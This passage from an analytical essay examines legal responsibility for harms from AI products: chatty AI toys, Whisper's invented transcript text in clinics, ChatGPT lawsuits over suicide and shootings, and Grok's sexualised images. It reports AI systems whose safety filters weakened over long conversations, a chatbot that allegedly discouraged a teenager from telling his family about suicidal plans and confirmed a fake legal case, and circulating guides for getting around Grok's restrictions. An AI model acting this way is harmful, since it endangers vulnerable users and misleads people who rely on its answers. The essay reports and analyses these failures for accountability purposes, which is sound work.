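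Other toys have not improved as much. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested three AI toys with accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and judged 27 percent of their outputs inappropriate for children, although all three had safeguards. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven toys in November 2026. Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But a stuffed panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives, and a plastic bunny made by Alilo gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row. The filters in both toys weakened as the conversations went on, the same failure OpenAI had described fifteen months earlier.

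Politicians and shops mostly put pressure on the toy makers. In December 2025 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to several of them, complaining that their toys rely on AI systems "not meant for children under 13" (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys*, 2025). In February they were still asking FoloToy's chief executive for clarification (letter from Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). After PIRG's 2026 report, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys it had flagged (Belsky, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, 2026). On 3 December Amazon went further, withdrawing many AI toys and placing strict controls on future ones (Ulanoff, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, 2026).

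A shop has no access to the model and takes no part in the conversation, but unlike OpenAI, it can refuse to sell a toy whichever model the toy uses. More than 155 child safety groups and experts had asked Amazon and eBay not to sell the toys until independent tests show they are safe. They noted that many sellers advertised toys for three-year-olds but listed them for ages 16 and over. Those sellers have almost certainly read the model developer's terms.

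### Words that nobody spoke

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, in September 2022 for anyone to download. The model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits, warned that Whisper's transcripts could include words nobody had spoken. It also recommended against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" such as decision-making, where errors could have serious consequences.

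Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured the problem in *Careless Whisper* (2024). In 2023 they ran 13,140 short audio clips through Whisper, taken from a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group without it. They compared the transcripts with the recordings and found invented phrases or whole sentences in 187 clips, or 1.4 percent. The rate was 1.7 percent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent for the others. Inventions were more common where a speaker paused for longer, apparently because the model tended to fill silence with text. The researchers judged 38 percent of the inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or made up facts about somebody.

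A medical appointment contains many clips, so a rate of 1.4 percent per clip adds up. If an appointment consisted of 50 clips, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51 percent. The rate in a real clinic might be higher or lower, because patients there talk about different things, in different rooms, with more interruptions.

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a transcription tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The article also described a Whisper transcript from outside Nabla's tool that included an invented drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics", and quoted a developer who had found invented text in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. Hilke Schellmann, one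 of the article's two reporters, was also a co-author of *Careless Whisper*.

Here OpenAI had predicted both the error and the kind of setting where it would matter. But because Whisper is an open-weight model, OpenAI could see very little of how it was used. Nabla must have had a copy, since it told AP that it had fine-tuned Whisper on medical language, and OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for Whisper on its own servers.

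Nabla also knew that Whisper could invent text, and told AP it was addressing the problem. It said that no model is perfect and that doctors had to check and approve each note. But the tool deleted the original recordings, for what Nabla called data safety reasons, so doctors would have had to catch an invented symptom from memory.

Nobody outside Nabla could test the tool in the setting where doctors used it. Koenecke and colleagues had tested the original model on research interviews, and Nabla had since adapted its version. The audio from 7 million appointments went only to Nabla, which did not keep it. PIRG, by contrast, could buy Kumma for $99 and publish what the toy said. Medical privacy is a good reason not to keep recordings of patients forever, but it does not explain why Nabla could not keep a small sample, with the patients' consent, and have somebody compare it with the notes.

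Since March 2025, OpenAI has released newer speech models that it says make fewer errors. These help companies that switch, but they don't change the copies of Whisper that people have already downloaded.

### What a usage policy is for

The warning about Whisper had less legal force than the policy that FoloToy broke. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, explains that model cards are not enforceable contracts, whereas developers make usage policies binding by putting them in their terms of service or licences. OpenAI released Whisper under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that places no limits on use, so Nabla did not breach any terms by ignoring the recommendation.

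Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers, which together prohibited 127 different uses. Anthropic's policy listed 69, OpenAI's 46 and some others fewer than ten. Only 8 of the 30 restricted medical advice. The policies differ so much that a company could often find a developer whose policy allowed its planned use.

Some current terms are more detailed. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policies have prohibited tailored medical advice without the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, allows health advice to consumers if a qualified professional reviews it first and the company discloses that it is using AI. The hypothetical clinic would have broken either rule, because no clinician saw the reply about the weekly tablet before the patient did. Google's terms for developers using its Gemini models prohibit services directed at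 people under 18 or likely to attract them, which clearly covers a teddy bear.

Klyman describes usage policies as a way to shift responsibility and liability from the developer to the user. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires users to cover any claim against Meta that arises from their use of the model. If a small toy company signed such a licence and a family sued Meta over the toy, the company would have to cover the claim, even if that bankrupted it.

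Klyman thinks the policies work reasonably well on businesses, whose lawyers avoid unnecessary risks, and badly on individuals. Some people who produce forbidden content are the ones the policies are meant to protect, such as someone who asks a chatbot about harming themselves. Developers have cited their terms against such users in court, which is much harder to defend than citing them against FoloToy.

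Very little is known about enforcement. Klyman reports that 10 of 14 developers disclosed some general details of how they enforce their policies, and that Google disclosed it had taken no action under its generative AI policy. With open-weight models, a developer usually cannot see a violation. Klyman suggests that this may be one reason why open developers prohibit slightly more uses on average than closed ones (24.5 against 20), since a ban is easy to add when nobody enforces it.

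PIRG tested the first step of enforcement in March 2026 by signing up as a developer. Futurism reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what PIRG wanted to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. Asking about intended use would alert an honest toy maker to the problem, and if a dishonest one lied, the AI company could later rely on the false statement.

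### Whether a ban helps the developer or hurts it

The best argument for usage policies is that they let a developer give customers useful information with little effort. FoloToy was warned that children needed special protection, and Nabla was warned of a specific defect that it could not easily have found from a few trial recordings. A binding policy also gives the developer a clear right to cut off a customer without arguing over whether the product is dangerous, and OpenAI used that right within days.

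Courts and legislators have some reason to reward developers for ruling out uses. If a ban only increased a developer's liability, its lawyers would advise it to publish fewer warnings. In American tort law, a supplier can sometimes rely on an informed buyer to warn others, and the EU AI Act excuses a provider from helping with a high-risk use that it has clearly excluded.

But a developer that forbids a use has thought of it. OpenAI could not plausibly claim that it never expected anybody to use its models around children, or to use Whisper where mistakes are dangerous. Klyman notes that more than 40 of the 127 prohibited uses concern potentially illegal content. He takes this as a sign that developers see these uses as real risks of their models and want to reduce their liability.

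However, a ban is not always good evidence that a developer foresaw the use. Klyman also found that many developers copy their policies from other organisations, so nobody may have thought carefully about each item. All 30 policies prohibit breaking the law, but this does not mean that all 30 developers had foreseen every crime. A specific warning is much stronger evidence. Whisper's model card warns that transcripts may include words nobody spoke, which could only have been written by people who had seen it happen.

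A ban is usually some evidence that the developer predicted the use, so it makes more sense to ask what else the developer could have done. After releasing Whisper, OpenAI could not have done much more. It had described the error accurately, and Nabla knew about it, chose the setting, earned the money and controlled the recordings. Most of the responsibility for checking the tool in clinics therefore belongs to Nabla, and some to the hospitals that bought it. The remaining case against OpenAI is that it released Whisper under a licence that did not make its own advice binding. A binding restriction would have been hard to enforce, but some of the cautious lawyers at Nabla's hospital customers would have noticed it.

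OpenAI has a weaker excuse for Kumma. It ran the model, presumably charged for each conversation, knew that its safeguards weakened in long ones, and could have asked FoloToy what it was making. FoloToy still deserves more of the blame, since it sold the bear and could have tested it in an afternoon. But a developer that does not ask its customers about their products has little reason to assume they will follow its rules.

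## ChatGPT users who harmed themselves or others

OpenAI deals directly with ChatGPT's users, whereas it reached the children who talked to the bear through a toy company and the hospitals through Nabla. It trains the model, runs the app, writes the instructions that shape the replies and stores the conversations, so it is both developer and deployer. When a user comes to harm or harms someone else, OpenAI has no business customer to blame and can only blame the user. Families, shooting victims, several US states and a Canadian province have sued OpenAI since 2025. They base their claims as much on what its records showed as on what it should have predicted.

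### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. Over the following months he confided in it about his anxiety and then about suicide. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

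Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* calls Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". GPT-4o, the model he used, stored personal details from his chats, wrote in a warm, human manner, and gave flattering replies that kept conversations going. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm. In 2022 ChatGPT refused to discuss the subject. In May 2024, days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to let users feel heard and never quit the conversation, while not encouraging self-harm. In February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content and required only extra care. These changes were not obviously careless, since a flat refusal can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, but they do show that OpenAI had thought about users like Adam.

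According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software, which scores each message for signs of danger, flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. It flagged two or three a week in December 2024 and more than twenty a week by April. ChatGPT's stored notes on him included his age. In some replies, it discouraged him from letting his family find out what he was considering. The lawyers say OpenAI never cut off a conversation with him, although ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

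In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had written that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. It pleaded "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" and cited its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. In a public statement, OpenAI (2025) said the family had quoted the chats selectively. It filed the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check whose account is fairer.

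The two accounts are partly compatible, since ChatGPT could have pointed Adam to help 100 times and still have given him replies that made things worse. OpenAI's figure is good evidence that its safeguards did something, but it also weakens the claim that his use was unforeseeable, because each referral was a response designed for someone in danger. The ban in OpenAI's terms also weakens that claim. California's test for a defect covers reasonably foreseeable uses, so the misuse defense depends on the use having been unforeseeable, which looks like OpenAI's weakest argument. Its argument about causation is much stronger, because a jury would have to decide whether a boy with a long history of suicidal thoughts would have died without ChatGPT, and the chat logs alone may not settle that.

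The family also has evidence that OpenAI could have learned more before release. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 percent of the time in single-question tests, but only 73.5 percent of the time in whole-conversation results that OpenAI published in August 2025. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested the model's safety almost entirely on single questions, although it had designed the product for long conversations. If they are right, OpenAI largely skipped the kind of test PIRG ran on the teddy bear, which involved talking to it for up to an hour.

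The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a judge combined it with eleven other suits and paused them all until a trial judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. In August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

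One early dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has called it a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and product liability law does not cover services. The judge in the Character.AI case treated that app as a product for claims about its design features. If the San Francisco court sides with OpenAI, the negligence claims should survive, so the court would still have to consider what OpenAI ought to have foreseen. In April 2026 the judge in a related federal case, over a murder-suicide, refused to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

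### From prediction to knowledge

When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it could certainly have predicted that some teenagers would tell a friendly chatbot about suicidal thoughts, but not that Adam Raine would. By the spring of 2025, its servers held his age, his messages and a rising number of warnings. At that point the old problem of how generally to describe a harm mostly disappears, because the logs contain the user's own description of it. A court can ask what the company knew, when it knew it, and what it did next.

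Software produced the 377 flags, and the figures do not show that any employee read the flagged messages, so OpenAI may have stored them without anyone there knowing what they said. The software could also be badly wrong. A few hours before Adam's mother found him, it scored the last image he uploaded at 0 percent for self-harm risk. The family's lawyers present this score as a failure of the system, which it was, but it also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger that night. Negligence also covers what a company should have known, however, and a careful company would probably have had someone look at a 16-year-old's account long before it had 377 flags.

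According to the National Law Review article, AI companies can no longer successfully defend themselves by saying "we couldn't have known." That seems right for the type of harm, which is now thoroughly documented, but too strong for individual users. A company that knows some of its users are planning violence may still not know which ones.

### Two shootings

A widow has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield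 OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

A victim's family has also sued OpenAI over the Florida shooting for negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. The claim depends on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, about the gunman. OpenAI has a fair defence if his questions looked ordinary one at a time, but if his account as a whole would have alarmed anyone who read it, the question is whether someone should have read it.

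On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Employees had discussed what she wrote, but the company decided not to tell the police because her messages did not meet its threshold of evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. British Columbia alleges that managers overruled an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

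OpenAI had reason to set a high threshold for calling the police, since many people write violent things and never act on them. But a threshold that requires immediate danger will miss anyone who plans over months, and suspending the account made it less likely that OpenAI would see the danger become immediate, because a banned user can go to another chatbot or plan in private. The ban kept her off that account but did not protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge. It is much harder to say whether a call to the police in June would have prevented a shooting eight months later, and the plaintiffs will have to show that it would have.

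People suing OpenAI in California over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting may have to bring their claims in Canada instead. Thirty new plaintiffs, including survivors, brought the number of claims to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers say that any legal action belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Days later the province itself sued in California. Its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

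On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed and set their release for 8 December, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). She did not accept the company's argument from the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, but allowed narrow redactions, mainly of tactical advice and guidance on weapons. Her order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable, but it will let outsiders judge whether the company's reviewers made a reasonable decision with the information they had.

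### The therapist's duty to warn

American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a Supreme Court of California case. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him when he promised to avoid her. He later killed her. The court held that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is likely to attack a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person.

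*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 states require therapists to warn or protect potential victims and another 17 permit them to. Lior, a law professor, argues for extending a narrow version of this duty to AI companies. She considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because software had flagged the content and people had reviewed it. She also sees an advantage in letting courts avoid the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a defective product and ask only whether the warning signs were strong enough that the company should have stepped in.

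A therapist's duty rests on knowing about a danger that the victim can't see, and OpenAI may similarly have known things about the shooter in June 2025 that her neighbours did not. The comparison is weaker on training, because even therapists predict violence poorly, and content moderators have less expertise and usually only text to go on. A court can also judge a therapist by the standards of the profession. Moderators don't belong to a profession with such standards, so the obvious measure is the company's own reporting threshold, which the company can set as high as it likes.

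Another difficulty is identifying the victim. Poddar's doctors knew whom he meant to kill, while a chatbot user may threaten a school, a city or nobody in particular. Lior notes that some courts have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others have wanted a closer link to the victim. A stalking victim's suit against OpenAI seems designed for the stricter courts. She alleges that GPT-4o's design created a foreseeable risk of harm "directed at identifiable individuals", as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says that OpenAI once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for activity involving mass casualty weapons, but warned none of the people named in his chats. If that is accurate, her case is closer to *Tarasoff* than either shooting is.

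Lior would extend the duty to self-harm too, and suggests that users could name an emergency contact. Her example is a suit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who allegedly came to believe he was in a romantic relationship with its Gemini chatbot before he killed himself. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that Google never restricted it. The flags were a good reason for someone to review the account, though their number is weak evidence of how alarming the messages were. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's own replies contributed to their son's death, so they can sue over what OpenAI's product did without having to prove that the company should have called someone.

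### The cost of watching everyone

A therapist has a few dozen patients, whereas ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' petition in the San Francisco Superior Court file. At that scale, even excellent software for detecting dangerous users would produce an enormous number of false alarms. Suppose that one user in a million (700 people) is planning a serious attack, and that the software catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 693 real planners and about 700,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be right. Human reviewers could discard most of the false flags, but only by reading the private conversations of hundreds of thousands of people.

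Those conversations include medical questions, legal problems and accounts of failing marriages. Lior worries that a broad duty would push companies into surveillance and give governments access to what they collect. It could also discourage people from mentioning suicidal thoughts, to a chatbot or to anyone, if they expect the chatbot to report them.

Lior suggests that weak privacy norms online make a duty to warn easier to justify, since a company, unlike a therapist, breaks no strict promise of confidentiality. This is the least persuasive part of her argument, because people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor, and weak legal protection for those secrets is a poor reason to protect them less. Her practical proposal, that companies let staff read only the conversations software has flagged, is better. She also recognizes that a broad duty might tempt companies to stop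 monitoring so that they could claim ignorance, though she expects courts to reject that defense now that the harm is so well documented.

Most of the harm to privacy comes from treating a police report as the only possible response. Ending a conversation, showing a helpline or alerting a parent who has agreed to it does much less harm when the software is wrong. Suicidal thoughts are also far more common than plans for mass murder, so a larger share of flags for suicide risk would be correct. A sensible duty would therefore require a company to act early inside its own product and report to the police only cases that a trained person has reviewed. By the family's account, OpenAI would have trouble meeting that standard in Adam Raine's case. OpenAI might meet the standard in the Tumbler Ridge case, depending on what the chats contain.

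### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states' examples include replies that assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, encouraged delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for younger users.

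A deception claim avoids some of the hardest problems in the Raine case, because the states do not have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen a particular death or that ChatGPT caused it. They can compare what the company told the public with what it had learned from its whistleblowers, tests and logs. For example, the states treat OpenAI's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as claims about safety. The eight suits are not fully independent, however. The states coordinated them and share the same lawyers, and long passages are identical. A win for one state would also do little for the families, who would still have to prove their own cases.

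### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts have treated lawyers who use ChatGPT very differently. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of filings that contain invented citations, and have generally held whoever signed the document responsible for checking them.

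OpenAI could have foreseen this error, and it warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. But foreseeability hardly matters in these cases, because the judge is enforcing a lawyer's duty to the court and OpenAI is not a party. Fining the lawyer therefore does not show that OpenAI did nothing wrong. A client who lost a case because of an invented citation could sue the lawyer and might try to sue OpenAI too, but would have a much easier case against the lawyer.

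Lawyers can reasonably be expected to do more than most users, because they are trained, their clients pay them to be careful, and they can look up a case in a legal database in a few minutes. The doctors using Nabla's tool were trained too, but they had no recording to check the notes against. Adam Raine was a child in a crisis that had damaged the judgment he would have needed to question the replies. The patient with the weekly tablet falls somewhere in between. She could have read the leaflet in the box, but the clinic had offered her the chat service for that kind of question.

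## Sexual deepfakes from open and hosted image models

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image of a real person naked or in a sexual act, usually made without their consent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) notes that people made such images with photo editors long before generative AI, and that by 2020 a single bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. A company that releases a capable image generator today cannot plausibly say that it did not foresee this use, but companies differ greatly in how much they can do about it. Stability AI lets anyone download its Stable Diffusion image models and cannot control the copies. Elon Musk's companies run the chatbot Grok and own X, the social network where Grok posts its images, so they could have stopped the misuse at any point.

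### Variants of a model that anyone can download

People who download Stable Diffusion can adapt it, for example to imitate a style of drawing, and share their version on public sites. Some versions are made to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 image models on one popular site that their makers had tagged as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. The makers used the tag loosely, since one "celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

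That count includes variants of several original models. The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants from two sites. About 7 percent of those derived from Stable Diffusion (810 of 10,991) depicted real people, compared with 29 percent (1,271 of 4,358) of those derived from a newer family of open models from another company. Of all the variants that depicted real people, 96 percent depicted women.

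These figures count models, not images. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images with the models, and a single download could lead to no images or to thousands. Makers tagged only about 15 percent of the celebrity models as suggestive or explicit, but they had good reason to leave such tags off because the site banned sexual depictions of real people. The study also leaves out variants that people keep to themselves or trade in private groups. It therefore can't show how many sexual deepfakes came from Stable Diffusion, but it shows that tools for making them were easy to get.

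The sites that host these variants can do much more about them than the original developer can. On one of the two sites, 799 of 7,119 Stable Diffusion variants depicted real people, compared with 11 of 3,872 on the other. The second site prohibited content that depicted people without their explicit consent, whereas the first site's rules mainly covered the sample pictures that advertised a model. Part of the gap may also come from the sites attracting different people. Still, the first site could enforce a rule when its operators chose to. It prohibited realistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models made for that purpose. Hosts also need little foresight to spot models of real people, because makers usually name them after the person they depict.

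### Whether an open developer can answer for later use

Kapoor and colleagues argue that an open developer would find it "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" to comply with policies that hold it accountable for what others do with its model. Once it has published the weights, it can neither withdraw the copies nor see how people use them. Its licence can forbid a use, but such terms are hard to enforce and easy for malicious people to ignore, such as someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate. When OpenAI objected to what a talking teddy bear was saying, it could suspend the toy maker's account, but Stability AI has no account to suspend when someone misuses a downloaded copy of its model.

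"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judges open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people could already do with closed models and older tools. For several kinds of misuse, it found too little evidence of added risk. For sexual images made without consent, it found considerable added risk, because people can adapt an open model to depict a specific person and then pass it on to others with no technical skill. Several of its authors worked for organisations that release or promote open models, including Meta, but the paper does not play down this harm. It describes action against the people who distribute these adapted models as feasible and warranted.

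After release, a developer can still stop offering an old version, ask hosting sites to remove deepfake variants, and tell the public what it has learned about misuse. It can also mark the model's pictures so that others can trace them, although Hawkins and colleagues point out that people may be able to remove the marking from their own copy of the model. None of these measures changes copies that people already have.

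The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that a developer can act on its foresight before it gives up control, when it chooses the training data and decides whether to publish the model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest filtering more of the sexually explicit material out of the data before training, though they concede that this has limited effect because other people can easily train the model further. The 34,439 celebrity models were uploaded by 2,804 people, one of whom had uploaded 975. Filtering might discourage the many who made only one, but the few prolific makers would probably get around it, and everyone else could still download their work. Filtering would therefore do more good if the hosting sites also removed what the prolific makers upload.

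Refusing to publish would be far more effective, but it would give up the benefits of openness. Researchers can study an open model, small companies can build on it, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to anyone. A developer may also argue that withholding a new model is pointless because older open models will remain in circulation, but the Oxford figures give some reason to doubt this. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month the newer family of open models came out, and by December 44 percent of the new variants of that family on the main site depicted real people. The timing does not prove that the new models caused the increase, but it suggests that a better open model adds to the harm even when worse ones are freely available.

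Kapoor and colleagues are right that an open developer can't supervise its users. They object to rules that would hold developers responsible no matter how others adapt a model, but this objection has much less force against a duty to take care over the release itself. A careful developer could follow their method, which is to identify the threat, look at the existing risk and defences, and then estimate what the new model would add. They warn that the method is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it does not weigh risks against benefits. They also want open developers to state which safety measures they have taken and which they are leaving to others. A developer can do that even if it cannot prevent anything after release.

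### Eleven days of Grok

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people by asking Grok. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that users flooded the chatbot's account with requests to undress women and children in photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos posted online were enough to make such images, and that the victims included politicians and reportedly minors.

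The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, about three a second, including 23,000 of children (The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*, 2026). Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period and, with the help of AI, classified 65 percent of the sample as sexualised (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center put the number of sexualised images of women alone at 1.8 million or more over nine days.

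The overall estimate is fairly reliable because the sample was large and the share was high. The figure for children is less precise. It rests on only about 100 images, so chance alone could have moved it by about a fifth in either direction. "Sexualised" is also a broad category that does not always mean nudity, and a picture seldom shows whether the person in it had consented. These limits make little difference to what the company should have noticed, because Grok was posting the pictures publicly on the company's own network, where staff could find them without searching private logs.

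X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Charging probably reduced the number of images, but it did not stop anyone willing to pay, and The Star reported that people without a subscription could still edit images and digitally undress people. The technical restrictions were the relevant safeguard, and nothing about the misuse suggests that the company had to wait sixteen days to see that it needed them.

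Grok's restrictions were not fully effective. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. In its stock market listing documents, Musk's SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

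The European Commission, the British media regulator Ofcom, and the British and Irish data protection authorities each opened formal investigations connected with AI-generated sexualised images, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (*Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, July 2026). The Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that this duty should have helped prevent the scandal. Writing in December, almost a year after the images appeared, she still treats the investigation as a test for the EU and asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce existing ones.

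The older rules fit Grok well because the chatbot published its pictures on a very large platform. They fit other services less well, such as a website that makes a sexual deepfake and gives it privately to one customer. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated systems, supported a new ban, arguing that the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how such images spread on platforms.

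### The 2026 ban

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on sexual deepfakes. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added one in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits supplying or using an AI system that makes "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing.

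Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A company that breaks the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

A provider breaks the law if its system's intended purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the law if the system's design, training, capabilities or features make this "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without "significant technical modification", and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that the provider sees or hears about.

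The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when people try foreseeable ways around them. A provider that keeps control of its system, such as by offering it through a website, might also have to track and report misuse. Under this test, limiting the feature to subscribers would not have been enough for Grok, and the guides circulating in June would have been a reason to fix the restrictions again.

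The Act's rule on sexual deepfakes is much stricter than its treatment of high-risk uses such as recruitment, where a company can avoid duties by consistently excluding the use in its documents. The preamble lists usage restrictions among the safeguards against sexual deepfakes, but the article also requires technical measures, so a ban in its terms of service alone will not protect a provider.

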